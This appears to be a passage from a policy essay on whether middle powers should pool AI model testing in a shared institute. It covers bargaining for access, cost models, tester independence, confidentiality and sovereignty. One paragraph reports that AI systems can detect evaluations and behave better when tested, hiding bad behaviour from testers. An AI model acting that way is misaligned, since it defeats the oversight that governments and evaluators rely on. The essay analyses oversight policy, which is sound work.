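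The centre also took a long time to build. Governments signed its treaty in 1973, and it began regular forecasts in 1979. Middle powers that want results sooner would have to start with an agreement between existing institutes and negotiate a treaty while those institutes work together.

### Would a bloc get better terms?

Neither precedent solves the problem of access, so supporters of a shared institute often fall back on bargaining power. Their argument needs four premises:

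1. American developers or the US government want something that middle powers have.
2. Losing it from the whole group would hurt them much more than losing it from one country.
3. The members would actually withhold it together if negotiations failed.
4. The party they are negotiating with is able to grant access to models.

There is good evidence that middle powers have something to offer. Brookings lists chipmaking machines, wafers, specialised memory and other products from Europe, Japan and South Korea on which American technology companies depend. These countries are also large markets. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, is more about access to frontier AI than testing, but testers need that access too. It recommends finding points of leverage in the supply chain because these help in almost every future it considers. They matter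 most if AI advances quickly and cheap alternatives fall far behind, since the US government would then have the strongest reasons to restrict the best models.

The speakers in Ottawa disagreed about how much leverage Canada has. One adviser thought "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the right chips, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant had heard from employees of frontier developers who wanted middle powers to step in. Their support may help, though these employees don't decide who gets access to a model.

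The benefit of acting together depends on what the members offer. Countries gain a lot by pooling access to their markets, since a developer can do without one small country's customers. For the most advanced chipmaking machines, the Netherlands already has most of the leverage, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Portugal would gain a lot from joining a bloc with the Netherlands, which would gain less and might bear most of the retaliation.

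The weakest part of the argument is therefore the assumption that the members would act together. A country with something valuable can trade it for its own access, as Britain might have been tempted to do when Washington restored AISI's access in October. Brookings describes European states competing over who hosts computing centres and whose company leads, and notes that Japan and South Korea don't fully trust each other with technology. Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that the current political economy of AI makes international coordination close to impossible.

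The American restrictions have not necessarily made cooperation easier. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how fear of an American "kill switch" has strengthened the case for national control over AI. A government that reacts this way may fund a national model before a shared laboratory. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges AI safety advocates to turn from global governance to national interests. A shared institute can still fit that advice, provided each member can tell its voters what it gets for the money. The contribution-for-access rule would help, since a member that made its own deal and stopped contributing would lose the shared results.

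Slow decisions are another problem. The American order against Anthropic was over within three weeks, so a group that needed a month to agree on its response would have been too late. Members could partly solve this by agreeing on the response beforehand. For example, any cut-off longer than two weeks could automatically suspend joint purchases from the developer. Members would then not need an emergency meeting, though a nervous member could still refuse to carry out the suspension.

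Even a united and quick bloc might need to negotiate with Washington rather than with developers, since Washington can overrule a willing developer. Brookings expects that the US government might respond to a middle-power coalition with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security alliances. It also describes a draft State Department letter, which may never have been sent, warning partners in an American-led supply-chain initiative against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with that one. The United States has its own testing centre, so officials could easily label a rival institute duplicative.

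The members would also need American products to run their institute. Even Noetra, Japan's project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. An institute would need far fewer, but it would probably buy them from Nvidia too. Brookings advises middle powers to stockpile chips and not to present their own supplies as weapons, because open threats would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. That is sensible, but it weakens the bargaining argument, since leverage is less useful in a negotiation if nobody will mention or use it.

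Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) is more hopeful, citing earlier cyber crises in which middle powers did better together than apart. But states need permission to share access to an unreleased model, which they don't need to share warnings about an attack.

A bloc would probably do best in negotiations with a developer that Washington has left free to decide whether to cooperate. It could ask for more testing time, a version of the model without safeguards, or permission to share results with every member. A single agreement would also save the developer from negotiating with each country separately. If Washington firmly refused, the bloc would have to risk a trade dispute, and few governments would do that to see a model a few weeks early.

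Trade and foreign ministries could negotiate access for the group without involving the institute's testers, much as ECMWF's scientists don't negotiate their members' trade agreements. Developers would then have less reason to fear that a test result would be used in a tariff dispute.

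## Which costs fall when states share

A shared institute might be worth building because it could test models more cheaply, even if it got no better access to them than its members could get alone. The savings depend on the kind of cost. Expert staff, good tests and secure facilities are fixed costs, which an institute pays before it tests any models. Computing and the staff time to run the tests are costs per model. Checking answers in Malay, or studying the software that runs one country's waterworks, is local work that no other state is likely to do.

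Sharing reduces fixed costs the most, because a finding about GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same to produce whether one minister reads it or five. It does little to reduce the cost of local work. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* makes a similar distinction about building models. It compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies, and concludes that countries gain most by sharing the training.

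### Specialists and the tests they design

In September 2026 AISI offered £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority, to researchers who try to break models' safeguards. Normal civil service pay would not reach the top of that range. The most senior researchers get a base salary of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, according to AISI's advert, *Misuse Red Team*.

The AI Office pays less. The European Commission plans to hire the office's technology specialists for 2027 at grade FG IV. A Joint Research Centre advert for a job at that grade listed a basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month, or about €53,000 to €77,000 a year, at July 2025 rates.

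METR, the American non-profit, pays far more than either. Its August 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, offered $286,000 to $503,000 for running models on tasks and checking the results. Even the bottom of that range is well above AISI's top salary. METR's *Careers* page says its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies.

Five new national institutes would compete with one another for specialists who could earn several times as much elsewhere. If each wanted 20, they would need 100 in total, about as many technical staff as AISI has. The AI Office has had trouble filling far fewer posts. A shared institute might manage with 35 or 40 specialists, so sharing may be the only way for some states to get a full team, however much they pay.

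Test design is easier to price, because the AI Office has bought it from contractors. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for hacking and €1.8 million for loss of control. The total is €5.6 million, or a little over €200,000 for each of the 27 member states. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. If five states each ordered a private set at those prices, together they would spend €28 million.

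These fixed costs don't depend on the number of models, but an institute has to keep paying them. METR released a longer version of its main set of software tasks in January 2026. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Replacing it is expensive because METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks to learn how long each one takes a human. If a task takes an expert a month, a single attempt costs a month's pay.

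### Testing one more model

One attempt at one task is usually cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average hacking task at around $10, even with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the most expensive at under $60. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost more, roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

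Testing costs grow because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, trying each of AISI's 96 shorter hacking tasks five times would cost about $4,800. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Repeats matter because on one benchmark an agent's score fell from 60% for a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

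Long tasks are more expensive still. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. An attempt at one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. For its public ranking, Epoch AI gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks. Those 90 attempts would cost about $23,000 per model at $251 each, or $234,000 at $2,600 each.

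Even a poorly funded institute can't safely skip the long tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week's work. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking task that the leading models could reliably finish rose from about 2 hours to 14. On a benchmark of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. A small state could therefore test models' medical advice in its own language quite cheaply and leave the long hacking tests to a shared institute.

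The newest models aren't getting steadily cheaper to use either. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, paid $9,940 to run its standard set of tests on Claude Fable 5, twice what it paid for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. By September Anthropic had cut the price of re-reading stored text, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote much more.

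Staff time is often the tighter limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff test a new model. They connect it to their software, try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix any faults unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each real task, about 1,000 runs in all. This should take a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR warns that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited, and in May 2026 it had not published a measurement for GPT-5.5.

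Five institutes doing this work separately for the same model would together use at least five to ten weeks of a team's time. States could avoid some of this repetition without founding a new institution. Hugging Face complains that companies, academics and auditors keep paying for the same tests because most evaluators publish only a score. It wants them to publish their full logs in a common format, and software already exists to convert logs from Inspect. By its estimate, using each expensive result twice would save more money than every known technique for shortening tests. Governments could not, however, publish the full logs of tests they need to keep secret.

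### A worked example

Suppose *n* states each run their own institute. Each pays *F* for fixed costs and *L* for local work, and tests *m* models a year at a cost of *v* per model. In total they pay:

*n*(*F* + *mv* + *L*)

If they share an institute, they pay its fixed cost, *S*, once and test each model once. Every state still does its own local work, and together they also pay *K* for coordination, which includes meetings, secure links between governments and negotiations over what to test. The total is then:

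*S* + *mv* + *nL* + *K*

The following numbers are invented, in millions of pounds a year. Five states each have fixed costs of 20, test the same 12 models at 0.5 per model, and spend 3 on local work. A shared institute is larger than any of theirs, with fixed costs of 35, and coordination adds 5. It tests each model once, while each state still spends 3 on local work. Separately the states pay 145, or 29 each. Together they pay 61, or 12.2 each.

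Sharing saves the states 65 in fixed costs and 24 by testing each model once instead of five times. Subtracting 5 for coordination leaves a net saving of 84. Most of the saving comes from fixed costs, so the result doesn't depend much on the price of computing. If a model cost only 0.1 to test, which may be more realistic for today's shorter tests, the totals would be 121 for separate institutes and 56.2 for a shared one.

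The table shows what happens under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Total, separately | Total, together | Each state, separately | Each state, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 145 | 61 | 29 | 12.2 |
| Coordination costs 25 instead of 5 | 145 | 81 | 29 | 16.2 |
| Shared institute's fixed cost is 66, like AISI's budget | 145 | 92 | 29 | 18.4 |
| Both of these | 145 | 112 | 29 | 22.4 |
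| Small national institutes: fixed costs of 4, two models a year | 40 | 61 | 8 | 12.2 |

The five states in the original example would do better alone only if coordination cost more than 89. Matching AISI's budget makes less difference than one might expect, and the table slightly exaggerates that difference because AISI's £66 million already covers some of the cost of testing each model. With a budget that size, a shared institute still saves a little money with three members, but not with two.

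The last row matters most to smaller states. The original example assumes that each state would otherwise spend 29 a year, but Canada, Singapore and Australia all spend much less. If the alternative is a modest institute that tests two models a year, sharing costs each state 4.2 more rather than saving it money. In return, the state gets results on 12 models instead of two, from a much stronger team, which may well be worth the extra cost.

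Adding members also eventually stops lowering the cost per state if coordination becomes harder as the group grows. Suppose coordinating each pair of members costs 0.5 a year, which gives the original total of 5 for five members. The cost per state then falls to about 9.2 with 13 members but rises to 11 with 27. A permanent staff that deals with each government separately would slow the growth in coordination costs.

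### Why each state is tempted to wait

Once an institute publishes a finding, every government can use it, including those that paid nothing. Economists call this a public good, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good (2025)* applies the term to AI safety in general. The usual problem with public goods is free-riding, where people let others pay because they will benefit anyway.

In the original example, the shared work costs 46 a year, excluding each state's spending on local work. Suppose its findings are worth 15 a year to each of the five states, or 75 in total. The institute is worth building, and each state's share of the cost is 9.2. But each state would do better as the only one to stay out, because it would save its 9.2 and still be able to read the reports. The other four would pay 11.5 each and still come out ahead. If a second state also stays out, the remaining three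 have to pay 15.3 each, which is more than the findings are worth to them, so the institute closes.

Other governments already benefit from work that Britain funds. Britain's technology department (DSIT) awarded a £720,000 contract to produce the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, according to its *International Resource* (2025). More than 30 countries and international organisations supported the 2026 report, as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes, and anyone can read it. The sum is small enough that Britain need not care who else pays. AISI costs about 90 times as much, but besides its published reports, it gives Britain early results and answers to its own ministers' questions. Other governments can reasonably wait for AISI's reports as long as British taxpayers keep funding them.

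A shared institute could weaken the temptation to stay out by giving members something that outsiders don't get, such as full test logs, earlier results or the right to order a test. It should still share urgent warnings with outsiders, because an attack that succeeds outside the group can spread to members. The founding agreement could also take effect only after all five states had signed. A state would then have no reason to wait, because there would be no institute and no findings until it joined, but any one state could stop the project.

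Some free-riding does no harm. The institute spends nothing extra if Malta also reads a report, and collecting a tiny contribution might cost more than it brings in. The danger is that larger states whose money the institute needs will not contribute either.

### What a second tester is worth

Five separate institutes waste money, but each may notice something the others miss. If two testers work independently and each has a 30% chance of missing a given flaw, the chance that both miss it is 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

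Real testers are unlikely to be fully independent. If *p* is the chance that each one misses the flaw and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that the two testers' misses are independent, while 1 means that they always miss the same flaws. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. The second tester is then half as useful as it would be with a correlation of 0.

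The next table extends this to more testers. With three or more, the correlation alone doesn't determine the answer, so the last column uses the beta-binomial, a common statistical model in which some flaws are harder than others for everyone to find.

| Number of testers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
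| 3 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.6% |

Five testers who tend to make the same mistakes are therefore slightly worse than two who don't. This is a strong reason for a group of states to pay for one shared institute and one independent check on it, rather than five similar institutes. In the invented example, a second institute that tested all 12 models would cost 26 a year, raising the total from 61 to 87, still far below 145.

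Whether the second institute is worth £26 million depends on what it finds. If the models had ten serious flaws a year and the two institutes' results were independent, the second would catch about two flaws that the first missed, at roughly £12 million each. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, it would catch about one, for £25 million. A government might pay that to close off a route to a biological weapon, but not to learn that a chatbot gives poor legal advice. The states could save money by having the second institute repeat only the tests for the worst dangers.

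No one seems to have published an estimate of the correlation between real institutes, but there are several reasons to think it is well above zero. One is that some institutes buy from the same suppliers. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, is developing biological tests for the AI Office and had already won a similar contract from the American centre. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it belongs to a group led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, which will also supply the AI Office with threat models (descriptions of how someone might cause harm). If SecureBio overlooked a way to make a weapon, the AI Office and the American centre might both overlook it.

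Institutes also share tests. When the British and Americans examined Kimi K3 together, one of their two main tests covered only the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, according to NIST. The other, The Last Ones, simulated a company network. Working together saved effort, but these tests would not have shown either country whether Kimi K3 was unusually good at attacking industrial equipment.

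Shared software such as Inspect probably matters less than shared tasks, though a fault in how it marks answers could mislead everyone who uses it. In the international network's pilot, the three teams looked for mistakes only because their scores differed. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would have agreed on a score that was too low.

Institutes would still share some mistakes even if each wrote its own software. According to METR, AI systems can typically detect tests, and they behave better when they do. A model that hides bad behaviour from one institute will therefore probably hide it from others.

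Common methods can make each tester better, an advantage the correlation leaves out. But with a correlation of 0.5, they would have to cut each tester's chance of missing a flaw from 30% to about 15% before two similar testers did as well as two independent ones. States can get most of the benefits of both common methods and independence by sharing the software that runs the tests and records the results, while a second team writes its own tasks and chooses its own way of getting the model to perform at its best.

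An outside review is a much cheaper check than a second institute. AISI commissioned a review of its risk assessment methods for about £64,000, according to DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. That is about a thousandth of AISI's yearly budget. A reviewer can find a badly designed test or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but can't discover a dangerous ability that nobody tested for.

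## What a state gives up when it shares

Sharing an institute can save a state money, but it can also cost it some sovereignty. In AI testing, sovereignty comes down to four abilities, which a state can keep or lose separately:

- to choose what to test
- to see the full findings
- to judge whether the findings are sound
- to act on them

A small EU state that relies on the AI Office can comment through the AI Board before an evaluation starts, but it can't order an evaluation and has no right to the results. It can judge a result only if it employs someone who knows how to test a model.

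A state's ability to act depends least on who does the testing. Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, nine months before it announced an AI institute. But EU members have given up part of this ability, because only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A member state could ban a model from its own ministries, but it couldn't use those rules to take the model off the market.

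The table shows which abilities each arrangement preserves.

| Arrangement | Choose what to test | See the full findings | Judge the findings | Act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full national institute | Yes, if it can get the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, within any confidentiality agreement |
| Small specialised institute | In its speciality | In its speciality | Mainly in its speciality | Yes, within any confidentiality agreement |
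| Shared institute | Jointly with other members | Only if the founding rules say so | Only with experts at home | Yes, except for powers the members have handed over |
| Joint testing | Jointly with partners | Yes, for the joint tests | Yes | Yes, within the terms agreed with partners |
| Published results | No | No | Partly, with experts at home | Yes, but often late |

### The argument for a national institute

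The sovereignty argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some findings are too sensitive to share with other states.
2. A partner's interests may diverge from the state's own.
3. A state without experts can't check a partner's results.
4. Therefore each state needs its own institute.

All three premises are at least partly true, but together they support something much smaller than a full institute.

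### Findings that are too sensitive to share

Testers sometimes need secret information to design a test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might use them. Anyone who saw a test built around a flaw in the Finnish power grid, for instance, would learn about the flaw.

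Most of what an institute produces is less sensitive than that. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American institutes share with the whole network, by default, their testing standards, software and lessons about running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, and results for models already on sale. They should keep unreleased models and pre-release results out of the network, though they might share them with one trusted ally.

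Thurnherr was writing about two states with leading developers to protect. A smaller state has fewer such secrets, so the first premise mostly means that other states will withhold theirs from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) makes a similar distinction even for hostile states, arguing that there is little risk in writing benchmarks together but more in jointly testing how well a model can hack.

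A state may also be able to test a model without showing anyone the questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied biology questions. OpenMined put both in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, which produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The test took less than two hours.

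But this was a trial run with a public model and public questions, and Anthropic could read AISI's test code. The model, GPT-2, dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the trial doesn't show that the method would work on a frontier model. The American centre has also agreed to do research with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

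### Legal limits on sharing

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites this rule to explain why the Act doesn't cover AI systems solely for military or national security use. The Act still covers a model on general sale, even if an army also uses it.

Casolari (2023) points to a second limit. Article 346 of the EU's other main treaty lets a state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Commission therefore probably couldn't make Germany hand over a secret report on weaknesses in its waterworks. But according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security, because the EU's court has attached many conditions to such claims.

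These rules limit what the EU can demand from a government, but they don't stop governments from sharing secrets voluntarily. A group of states could do so under its own treaty, like the one that created the European weather centre.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle in practice. Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete data once they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. Britain's AISI isn't a regulator, so it's unclear whether it would qualify. The article does allow warnings, so the AI Office could presumably tell Britain about an urgent danger without handing over the evidence.

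Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised Article 78 for letting companies use trade secrecy to obstruct scrutiny. The July 2026 regulation addresses much of this complaint for the Office, which can now demand a model's weights, but does less to help a member government learn what the Office found.

An institute without legal powers also has to keep the promises it made to get access to a model. If the developer required confidentiality, the institute can't share its findings with a partner without the developer's permission. In January 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wouldn't even tell Parliament which developers had given AISI early access to their latest models, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

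The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI uses its findings in daily work with security agencies and foreign counterparts, so AISI evidently has some freedom to share them.

The simplest way to secure that freedom is to name the partners in the agreement with the developer. When the American institute announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it already planned to give the companies feedback jointly with the British institute (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). A shared institute could ask developers to accept all its member governments as recipients. Some developers would probably refuse, leaving the governments with only summaries.

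### How intelligence and cybersecurity partners share secrets

Governments already share material at least as dangerous as most test results. Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership, which grew out of a 1946 agreement between the first two. The state that supplies intelligence keeps control of it, so the others must ask before passing it on. Only people with a security clearance who need the information for their work may see it.

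Cybersecurity teams use a simpler system called the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by their international forum, FIRST. Recipients may not share a "red" message with anyone else. They can share an "amber" one with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, a "green" one with other security teams, and a "clear" one with anybody. A shared evaluation institute could use the same labels. If it found that a new model could break into common hospital software, it might label the warning amber and the attack code red.

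These rules protect the supplier but can leave the recipient unable to act. If Canada received a red warning about that software, it couldn't tell its hospitals until the sender agreed, whereas if Canadian testers had found the problem themselves, they could have called the hospitals that day. Members of a shared institute would therefore need to agree on how soon a secret finding must become a warning that others can use.

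Five Eyes is also an exchange between five countries with their own agencies, so it is closer to joint testing than to a shared institute. Its members have had decades to build trust, and a new group including, say, Germany, Japan and Brazil would probably share much less at first.

### When a partner changes course

A partner can also stop sharing. In March 2025, while Ukraine was at war, the United States paused intelligence sharing with it for about a week.

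The American AI institute changed more gradually. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a new name and mission for it in June 2025. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". The institute continued to test models under voluntary agreements, but its new tasks included assessing rivals' AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

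An ally could still use the centre's hacking tests after that. But a European government deciding whether to restrict an American model would have to remember that the centre's job included opposing unnecessary restrictions.

Allies that relied on published results probably lost more in June 2026, when the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings. On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the research continue and to publish it where possible (Budd, 2026). His letter also describes a 2 June executive order that set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

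The halt was apparently only partial, since the centre still published its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 that summer. A close intelligence ally may also see some of the classified results, but a country without such ties might have no results to read.

Britain changed its institute too. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name, AI Security Institute, better reflected its focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A country that had counted on it to test models for discrimination would have needed another evaluator.

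Both of these were national institutes, so owning one doesn't protect a state from a change of course. Americans lost the centre's reports along with everyone else. But voters can replace their own government, and they have no say over a partner's.

A shared institute spreads the risk of a government turning against independent testing. Suppose five governments each have a 20% chance of doing so over the next few years, independently of each other. A national institute then has a 20% chance of losing its government's support. If the five share an institute and decide by majority, at least three would have to turn against testing before the institute changed course, and the chance of that is about 6%. But there is a 67% chance that at least one government turns against testing, and it might stop paying.

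The 6% is probably too low, because governments influence one another and American pressure could move several at once. It also applies only if the members share control. If they all rely on one host's institute, as many states now rely on AISI, the risk returns to 20% and the others have no vote.

Members could prepare for a departure by requiring two years' notice and letting each state keep a copy of the tests and past results. A state can also have more than one partner. Germany, for example, comes under the AI Office but also issued a joint statement with Britain on AI safety in June 2026, according to AISI. The second premise supports having several partners much more strongly than it supports having none.

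### Who can check a partner's results?

The third premise is the hardest to dispute. Nine participants in the network's third exercise failed to notice that two models had been swapped in a summary, and a government without experts would have had no chance of catching the error.

Checking a developer's claims doesn't always require an institute. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian study of the company's own report on its models, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the best benchmark results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. A ministry could learn from this which claims to treat as unproven, but the researchers would have needed more access to find out whether the claims were true.

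A small team can also run some tests itself. In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing:

- Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests, in which staff also look for new ways to get the most out of the model, take another one to two weeks.
- The deepest tests use outside experts or studies of human users, and can take several weeks.

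A national team could run the light tests and leave the rest to a shared institute. AISI warns that light tests have low accuracy and may miss dangerous abilities. These tests could give a government reason to question a partner's result, but they couldn't prove that a model was safe.

At AISI's spending of £330,000 per employee, a team of ten would cost £3.3 million a year, a twentieth of AISI's budget. If some of the ten had security clearances, they could handle the country's own secrets, which deals with most of the first premise. But two resignations might leave the team with nobody who understood biology, and it would have to choose a few important results to check each year.

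The argument justifies a full institute only if the state could also get the same models as its partners and test them about as well, which few small states could do.

### Dependence on foreign developers

Critics of national institutes can argue that such an institute is sovereign only in form, because it depends on foreign companies for every closed model it tests. Brookings warns more generally that relying on the two superpowers for AI could leave "formal sovereignty superficially intact" while weakening practical control.

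Even AISI has drawn criticism for relying on developers to volunteer for tests. After Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that such an institute "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Dependence may also affect what an institute reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside testers need a good relationship with a developer to get its next model, so they may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings or soften their conclusions. An institute in this position would formally be free to choose its tests, but even without a threat from the developer, its director might hesitate to approve one that would embarrass the company.

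The developer's home government has influence too. *Against Comparative Advantage* compares access to AI with the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners get different levels of access depending on their alignment and investment. It cites reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a trip to Japan that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. It adds that a supplier can limit how much a customer uses a model, or how fast it runs, without cutting the customer off. Slow access could be almost as bad as none for an institute trying to finish its tests before a launch.

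This argument is right about closed models, but it also applies to shared institutes. A shared institute without legal powers would depend on the same developers, even if its members had somewhat more bargaining power together. A national institute has full control over its tests of open-weight models, and it keeps its skills when it loses access to a model. When AISI couldn't get Mythos 5.1 in September, its staff still knew how to build a cyber range. A national institute therefore lets a state make its own judgements about models, but does much less to reduce its reliance on developers for access to them.

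Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* treats sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four ways for middle powers to gain more control over AI. Another is to align with a superpower, and it recommends "informed dependence" for states that do. This means getting the terms of access in writing where possible, including when the other side may suspend access, and keeping enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems.

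According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a small group of officials increasingly decides who gets access, on terms that outsiders can't see. Written terms would therefore be an improvement. They wouldn't stop the White House from cutting off a foreign institute, but they could require a developer to give notice where the law allowed it, and let the testers keep their logs and share what they had already found.
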